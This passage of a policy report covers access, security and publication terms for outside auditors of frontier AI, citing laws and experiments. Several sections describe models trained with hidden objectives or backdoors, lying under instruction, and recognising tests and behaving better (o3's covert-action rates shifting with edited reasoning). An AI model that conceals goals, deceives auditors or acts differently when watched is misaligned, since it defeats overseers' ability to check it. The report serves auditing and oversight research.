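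xAI sued California just before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish them amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.

The property argument has a serious precedent in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data in which the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. A government that promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it may owe compensation. Developers who trained a model in 2022 could not have known that California would later ask for their data sources. But the court rejected Monsanto's claim for data it had submitted knowing the government might disclose it, and a high-level summary reveals much less than the data itself.

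In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that the law would force it to reveal specific secrets. This is awkward for a company, which has to explain what is unusual about its data to keep the data secret. The law's requirement for only a "high-level" summary may be a bigger problem for assessors than the lawsuit. A company can truthfully post that it used public websites, licensed material and synthetic data, which would describe almost any modern model.

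### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

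Most of the companies involved already publish frameworks for California, so an assessor will probably find little new to read. She may gain more from being able to take evidence to a second regulator.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go much further by requiring companies to give outside auditors access to their files. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day, and it had gone no further by early September. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports the bill, according to a Politico report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

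The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, though the text on Trahan's website misprints it as "10✖26". It has three tiers of duties. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and over $50 million in revenue across three years, would also have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion, would need continuous assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

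The annual auditor would check whether the company follows its framework. The licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which is harder and more useful because a company can faithfully follow a weak one. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company could dispute a bad finding but not edit it before officials saw it.

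The annual auditor and the licensed organisation would both get access to unredacted records, systems and staff, as far as reasonably necessary. A company could make the annual auditor read documents on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. For the licensed organisation, however, any security measures would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting secrets. The organisation's report would also have to describe every material limit on its access, so readers could tell how much it had seen before reporting that nothing was wrong.

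The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each report. If federal or participating state officials thought the company had blacked out too much of a licensed organisation's report, they could ask a senior Commerce Department official to compare the redactions with the original. Academics and journalists could not ask for this review, and the bill exempts the full report from the Freedom of Information Act.

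The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this rule, though the report would have been confidential. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

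Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Assessors might therefore gain the federal audits but lose some of what California and New York require. That looks like a good trade if the audits are rigorous. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. She also wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected people about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

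### Government testers who publish little

Government assessors often have the best access to AI systems but publish the least about them. The UK AI Security Institute has relied on agreements with companies instead of a legal power to demand access. In 2024, when describing its approach, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It planned to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. Anyone can request the unpublished information under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, but exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence would probably block most of it.

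One good reason for this secrecy, besides the risk of helping attackers, is that a company will show a government more if it trusts the officials to keep quiet. But other assessors then have to repeat the work or rely on a line in a system card saying that the institute tested the model. They can at least ask which version the institute tested, for how long, with what access, and whether the company has published the institute's main conclusion in full.

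Members of the EU's scientific panel face similar limits. Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, so they can't freely repeat what companies or officials tell them in confidence. Outsiders can see who sits on the panel and read the members' declarations of interest. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

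In the United States, there are also doubts about who directs the testers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI when it signed its agreements in May, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An informal reporting line doesn't mean that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did, because they see few of the findings. The same concern would apply to the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Department would license the auditors.

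The White House also has a voluntary AI security framework that it had not published by early September 2026. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter urging the White House to publish it. Assessors can't check whether companies follow the framework without reading it.

### The laws compared

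| Law and status in December 2026 | Who receives the information | What they receive | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation duties; in force | AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model; the public | Technical file; shorter file; summary of training data | Trade secrets; some open-source models; research before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
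| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | AI Office; chosen evaluators; the public | Full risk reports; access to models; summaries | Models at least as safe as earlier ones; sensitive details | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to the underlying duties |
| EU AI Act, evaluation powers; in force since August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Up to employee-level access, including weights and code | Disputed for internal tests; business secrets stay confidential | Same as for documentation |
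| California SB 53; in force | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and risk summaries; incident reports and internal-use risks | Models under 10^26 operations; redactions; incidents without serious harm, in most cases | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013; in force, challenged by xAI | The public | High-level summary of training data | Some security, aircraft and defence systems | None specified |
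| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | The public; state officials | Frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Smaller developers; redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act; a bill in the House | Outside auditors; Commerce Department; the public | Unredacted records, staff and systems; full reports; redacted reports | Models under 10^26 operations; security rules for auditors; redactions | $1 million per violation per day |

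## How much access an assessment needs

How much access an assessor needs depends on what she wants to find out. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but most assessors have to negotiate with the company, which will reasonably ask what each extra kind of access is for. Several experiments have measured how much different kinds of access help, and the results vary a lot between questions.

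### The argument against black-box audits

In January 2024, outside assessors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that nobody could audit a model rigorously that way. An assessor has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and some of those inputs are almost impossible to guess. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger could send millions of questions without finding it.

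The choice of questions can mislead an assessor who can only question an AI system. A developer who knows what she will ask can train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying flaw. She also can't examine the parts of the system separately, so when a chatbot refuses to discuss toxins, she may not know whether the model or a filter refused. The difference matters because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, since its explanations often don't match how it reached those answers.

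With white-box access, an assessor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would probably never think to write. The assessor can also alter the model's activations directly, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger with a prompt, and fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see what dangerous knowledge its safety training did not remove.

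Some of these methods work even on a closed model. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. An assessor without white-box access can therefore try attacks computed on open models, though she can't count on them to work.

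Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, saw more value in black-box testing. They called it the minimum for an informative audit, but did not settle when an auditor needs more. An auditor can repeat black-box tests easily and use the same method on any kind of model, with less risk of a leak. Cen and Alur also argued that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee now looks doubtful, because recent models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

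### The 2025 auditing game and what followed

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, an experiment in which they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams look for it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team limited to an API did not, according to a summary by Goyal and colleagues.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the methods that Marks and colleagues used. In "user persona sampling", the tester makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In "text completion", the tester removes the chat format and lets the model continue plain text. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. Both methods count as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either, so an assessor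 should ask for control over the raw text that goes into the model.

The game provides some support for deeper access. However, the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the outcome alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The game also involved only one hidden objective, which makes it weak evidence about audits in general.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having secret geopolitical loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

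With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58%. Another AI model wrote varied openings for text completion, and the agent read how the target model continued them. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but made little difference or lowered it on harder ones. One white-box tool, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22%.

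Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) suspected that white-box tools sometimes get credit for findings an auditor could have obtained by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

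When the models were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other white-box tools did not reliably help. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has to assume that the model's explanation may be false, so white-box access should help her, though not much with these tools.

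The benefit of white-box access can also depend on what is hidden in the model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and asked an AI agent to find them. All three white-box tools they tried helped the agent find a racial bias, but one, which steers the model by altering its activations, made the agent worse at finding an age bias.

All these results concern behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how researchers do this, and that a tool's benefits may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The tools may also improve, and a skilled person might get more out of them than an AI agent does. For now, an assessor who asks for white-box access will have a better case if she can name the tool she would use and show that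 it has worked on a similar question.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor needs access, data and computing power. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, asked the broader question of whether a company that refuses one of these could make up for it with more of another. They jointly varied how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries she can send, and how much computing power she has.

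The method needs an audit task whose correct answers the researcher already knows. She trains a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. The probe receives what an auditor with a given level of access would see and outputs the audit's result. Its size, measured in weights, represents the auditor's computing power. For every combination of access, queries and probe size, the researcher tries different training settings and keeps the best score.

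If P(a, n, p) is the best score with access a, n queries and a probe of size p, then a level curve joins all the combinations for which P is the same, like a contour line on a map. Suppose one curve passes through both of these points:

P(outputs only, 100 queries, p) = P(one internal layer, 50 queries, p)

The auditor could then do an equally good audit without access to the internal layer if she had 50 more queries. If P stays the same however much access she gets, extra access doesn't help with that task.

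**Fairness.** The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

A hiring tool that accepts 60% of men and 45% of women has an acceptance-rate gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. They gave probes between 4 and 100 queries to estimate a classifier's gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 weights or more. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

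A simple calculation shows why queries matter so much. Suppose a model accepts half the applicants in each group, and an auditor sends it 50 from each. If she just compares the two acceptance rates, the typical error in her estimate of the gap is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

An auditor measuring a gap in how a model behaves needs four times as many queries to halve the error in her estimate, and 10,000 to bring it down to 0.01. Access to the model's internals adds little to this measurement because the gap is in the outputs. To find out why the gap exists, she may need the training data or those internals. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased.

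A dishonest company might answer an auditor's query about one job applicant with the model's response for a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether the probe could detect such swaps. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

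A probe given only the model's yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of its number of queries or weights. Adding the model's raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08 on average, adding the layer nearest the output improved it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input improved it by another 0.05. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

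So access is decisive for this task, but even full access brought the average to only about 0.7. The simulated cheat was careful, picking a similar applicant about whom the model was equally confident. When the researchers didn't match confidence, the raw score was enough to detect the cheat almost perfectly. The cheat passed on real internal values for the wrong applicant, and the experiment doesn't test whether a company that invented those values would be easier or harder to catch.

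The final task was to detect lies told by four open language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model judged simple statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Llama once replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. A reply counted as a lie if the model answered wrongly when told to deceive but correctly under normal conditions. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

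The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe sees | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus six internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The single layer nearest the output provides most of the benefit, and an audit without it does slightly worse even with thirty times as much data. The other five layers add very little, so a company could reveal only that layer without weakening this audit much. The benefit varies between models. With text alone and 3,000 replies, a smaller probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on one model might give auditors of another too little access.

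An auditor would also want the probe to catch other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested it on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately chose a wrong option, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral chose wrong options, the probe did no better than guessing. It did slightly better on these lies when given only the text and word probabilities, and training it on more replies often made it worse at detecting new kinds of lie.

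A plausible explanation is that the probe had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which wouldn't appear in a model that lies for another reason. Assessors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so a detector that scores very well on known lies could give them false confidence.

The level curves also have limits. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the fairness and manipulation results may not hold for a real hiring tool. A better probe might achieve more with less access. Only someone with full access can draw the curves, so an auditor of a closed model must rely on curves from other models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. That seems sensible, although regulators would need curves for many more tasks before they could set specific amounts.

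### Models that recognise a test

The case for white-box access is strongest when a model may behave differently during a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, makes this argument about evaluations of whether humans could lose control of a model.

Some models mention in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affects their behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing such remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because she can't rewrite the model's reasoning halfway through.

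A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic checked the activations of its Mythos Preview model for signs of this and found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An assessor who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the cases. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

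Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get at least the model's raw chain of thought, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. If a company can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, it should let outside evaluators do so too. More generally, evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

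This last proposal may be the most practical. The company has already built the tools, so it can't easily argue that they are useless or impossible to provide. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but most of the evidence comes from the companies' own experiments. Those experiments are hard to interpret. If a model behaves worse after someone alters its activations, the change may have removed its awareness of the test or disrupted something else. Steering had mixed results in the auditing games, so there is reason to check which explanation is right.

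None of this matters much for an audit of an ordinary hiring tool, which is unlikely to detect that it is being tested. An assessor auditing such a tool would do better to negotiate for more queries.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and count information and time as part of access.

At the lowest level, evaluators get black-box access, which includes the chain of thought, a helpful-only version of the model and the option to turn off the filters. They also get basic information, such as the system prompt and how well the filters perform. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough to assess a minor update or a low-risk model.

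For a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, they suggest that evaluators should also be able to fine-tune it, see its output probabilities and read how the company ran its own tests. They believe companies could already provide this safely. The highest level adds access to activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a model whose release depends on the assessment's results. They wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model.

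All three levels allow at least 20 working days, the period appropriate for most evaluations under the Code of Practice. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but rarely long enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail, so deep access for a few days may be of little use. Output probabilities can save some time. If a model has a 2% chance of beginning its answer with "Yes", an evaluator can read that number instead of estimating it by asking the same question hundreds of times.

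Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access can't replace one another, while Goyal and colleagues found that they sometimes can. Both are probably right about their own examples. Enough queries will reveal a fairness gap because it shows up in the outputs, but a backdoor doesn't show up until someone finds the trigger, and even an assessor who has read the whole training dataset may miss it.

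Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. That confidence depends on more than how much access the auditors had. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Assurance level | Typical time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, chain of thought, output scores, some documents | "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that are hard to bring out; documents that don't match practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
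| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and any record or member of staff | "The company has had no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
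| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them" | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible and might take until 2027 even with prompt investment. Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

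The two scales match only roughly. Output scores belong to the lowest assurance level but the middle access level. The highest assurance level has no equivalent among the access levels because it concerns whether the company is deceiving the auditor, which no amount of access to one model would settle. An evaluator with three weeks of white-box access but no interviews or records would still be far from high assurance. An audit advertised as "with white-box access" may therefore justify less confidence than a customer would assume.

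### Questions that need documents, logs and interviews

The imaginary company described earlier tested its model on 40 questions about toxins. An assessor with the model's weights could ask it the same questions and count the usable answers. But she could not learn from the weights that the company's testers had wanted more time, whether a manager had overruled them, or whether they had run other tests and reported only the best results. To find out, she would need the test records, the emails and a conversation with the testers.

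An assessor may also examine the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can accurately describe a company's best-behaved model and still mislead people about the company as a whole, which may also have research versions and internal tools with broader permissions. Access to one model can't solve this completeness problem.

Even if an assessor tests the right model, it can behave differently in the finished product. A company may loosen a filter, connect a new tool or start sending some requests to another model, without changing any weights. The assessor needs the configuration records to confirm that she tested what customers are using, and some continuing check that this remains true. She also needs system logs and incident reports to find out what has already gone wrong, because a model doesn't store its past conversations with users.

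Security has little to do with how a model answers questions, since the machines that store the weights may be exposed even if the public interface is well protected.

Documents can also make access to the model more useful. As Casper and colleagues note, fine-tuning a model properly takes carefully chosen code and settings, which the developer may have spent weeks or months working out. An assessor with 20 working days could easily spend most of them rediscovering these. If her fine-tuning then failed to bring out a dangerous ability, she wouldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or she had trained it badly. She could also use the company's own test results to see which areas it had neglected, and start there.

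Written records have weaknesses too. A release checklist may describe a procedure that staff routinely skip, and a safety report may come from someone whose bonus depends on the launch. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote each document and what incentives the writer had, and to ask staff in different departments how the company makes decisions in practice. Staff may not speak frankly, especially with a manager in the room, but if their accounts of the same release decision differ, the auditor learns something about the company that she could not have learned by testing the model.

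## Agreeing on security, confidentiality and the right to publish

An assessor who needs more access than the law gives her has to sign a contract with the company. The contract sets out what she may examine, how she must protect it and what she may tell other people. Companies usually write the first draft of these contracts and seldom publish them. The most useful public example is the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers.

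### Scope and duration

A company may fear that an open-ended assessment will turn into a search for anything embarrassing or delay a launch, while the assessor may fear that the question is too narrow for even a correct answer to matter.

OpenAI offers outsiders three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to a model. In a methodology review, they read how OpenAI ran its tests and recommend changes. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, because the main experiment was to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outsiders have the equipment for that. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' comments and published which suggestions it had adopted and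 why it had rejected the others. The reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiment, so a methodology review provides less assurance than an independent evaluation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests defining the scope by the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or falsify before reporting publicly. The company then knows what is being assessed, and the evaluators can look wherever there is evidence about a claim. This works only if the claims are precise enough to be falsified, and Cotra thinks many are not. An assessor could ask for the claims in writing before she agrees to the scope. She could also reserve part of her time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that arise during the assessment, so that she doesn't have to justify every question in advance, as METR had to.

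The assessment period should start when the assessor's access works. If it starts when she signs the contract, a faulty login can use up a week of a four-week assessment. The contract should also cover what happens if the company replaces the model partway through. A short test can still be useful if readers know how short it was. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system tested and its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The assessor can ask the company to agree in advance that she may publish all of these.

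### Seven security risks

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out companies' fears about letting assessors in. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

The report lists seven risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from what an assessor can see, tamper with it, or learn how to bypass its safeguards. An assessor might expose something by accident, have her login stolen, or keep her access after she no longer needs it. The report rates each risk for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to the model's internals, its training data and the company's computing infrastructure. The ratings are rough expert judgements, but an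 assessor can use them to argue against blanket rules. If she only sends queries, for example, she shouldn't have to accept the precautions meant for someone who handles the model's weights.

Hurel and colleagues also assign each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. They recommend granting only the access a task needs, for a limited time, and planning as if an attacker will eventually get in. Attackers do target evaluators. METR reports in its *Updates* that attackers stole a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

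### Four ways to inspect a system without taking it away

The simplest method is for outside evaluators to work on the company's own computers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company can keep its files in-house and cut off access at any time. But a company that manages an evaluator's laptop can usually see which files she opens, and may guess from them what she suspects.

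A company's engineers can erase work that an assessor stores on its machines. In 2024, lawyers for the New York Times spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's engineers then erased part of their work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the lawyers had requested. An assessor should therefore have a protected, backed-up place for her notes. The company's security staff may need logs of her activity, but the teams she is assessing don't need them.

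For more sensitive material, a company can offer a supervised room with a computer that has no internet connection. Visitors typically leave their phones outside and follow strict rules about notes. OpenAI agreed to a room of this kind in 2024 so that lawyers for a group of authors could inspect its training data. Such a room suits reading documents and searching a dataset, but not long experiments that need the assessor's own software. The supervisor can also tell the company what the assessor looked at. As a compromise, a neutral firm can supply a supervisor who checks what leaves the room and tells the company nothing else.

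Remote queries allow experiments on a model's internals. The assessor sends code, the company runs it next to the model, and only the result comes back. Take the lie detector that Goyal and colleagues tested, which did much better once it could see one internal layer. Suppose that layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, and an answer is 500 tokens long:

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 numbers

The detector turns the five million numbers into one score, so the company can release the score without releasing the numbers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already lets researchers run experiments like this on open models.

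Companies have some reason to fear that even small results will leak secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the detailed scores available through OpenAI's ordinary API to recover the complete final layer of two of its smaller models for less than $20. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting the number and precision of the results they return. Assessors also need secrecy, because a developer who reads the code of an assessor's lie detector could train a model to fool it. Automatic checks on what the assessor's code sends back would give the company some protection without letting its researchers read the code.

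A remote assessor also can't see which model is answering, so a dishonest company could send her questions to a better-behaved version. To prevent this, the company can first give her a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Some chips can then sign a statement of which software and weights they have loaded. She can rely on that statement if she trusts the chip's maker.

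The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that an answer came from weights with the agreed fingerprint, and it reveals nothing else about them. A 2024 system called zkLLM produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is too slow to use for every answer from a much larger model, but the assessor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the company had swapped 5% of its answers and she checked 100, her chance of catching at least one swap would be:

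1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

This works only if the company can't predict which answers she will check. She would also need proofs for answers from the public product to know whether customers get the same model she tested.

### METR's six confidentiality levels

Companies also want to know how an evaluator will handle their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only a few of its own staff may see. Details of unreleased models, including who made them, are among the most restricted. The researchers testing such a model call it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and its maker "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the real names. Only these researchers can generate or read the model's answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. The names of documents and chat channels include their level, so nobody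 has to remember it.

Many of the leaks METR guards against are mundane. The screen outside a conference room may show a meeting's name. An employee who says that METR has no access to one model helps listeners work out which models it does have access to. A bet on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

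These precautions limit what the public hears from assessors. METR's staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They can say that one company's model scored higher than another's on METR's tests, but outside official statements they should avoid saying that no company is close to some ability. The rule is sensible because a sweeping remark by someone with inside access could amount to a leak, but it leaves some of the best-informed outsiders able to say little in interviews or on social media. Nearly everything they have learned must reach the public through the written report, so the terms for publishing it matter a great deal.

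### Who controls the report

Most assessors accept that a company should see a draft, because it may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. But if the company also has to approve the text, it can bargain over the tone and conclusions, or delay the report until few people care.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 allow assessors to publish their work only if the use is not commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, or version or snapshot of a model, that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. If an assessor tested an early checkpoint and OpenAI released a later one, her transcripts could stay confidential even after the launch. The contract's terms are also confidential, so she may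 need permission to tell readers how much control the company had.

Another excerpt is more generous. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers doing noncommercial work can publish results from the public version of a product without approval. They can also disclose what a law or court requires, though they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are good reasons, but the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's right of approval to them.

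METR's notices show how much publication terms can differ. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that this applied to no other report on METR's website. For its 2026 report on risks at four companies, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control. They could still weaken a finding by withholding the evidence for it. Even so, readers can be fairly sure that the 2026 report's conclusions are METR's own, which the notice on GPT-5 does not establish for that report.

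In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the discussions said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said redactions lead to arguments because a detail that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also help show how dangerous a model is.

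The same sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that its established partners choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

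The sources were anonymous and may have hoped to influence the talks, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. Anthropic has the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control", and new evaluators are probably the least able to resist pressure. OpenAI's reply describes better terms than its 2025 excerpts did, but this is an improvement only if its contracts have changed to match.

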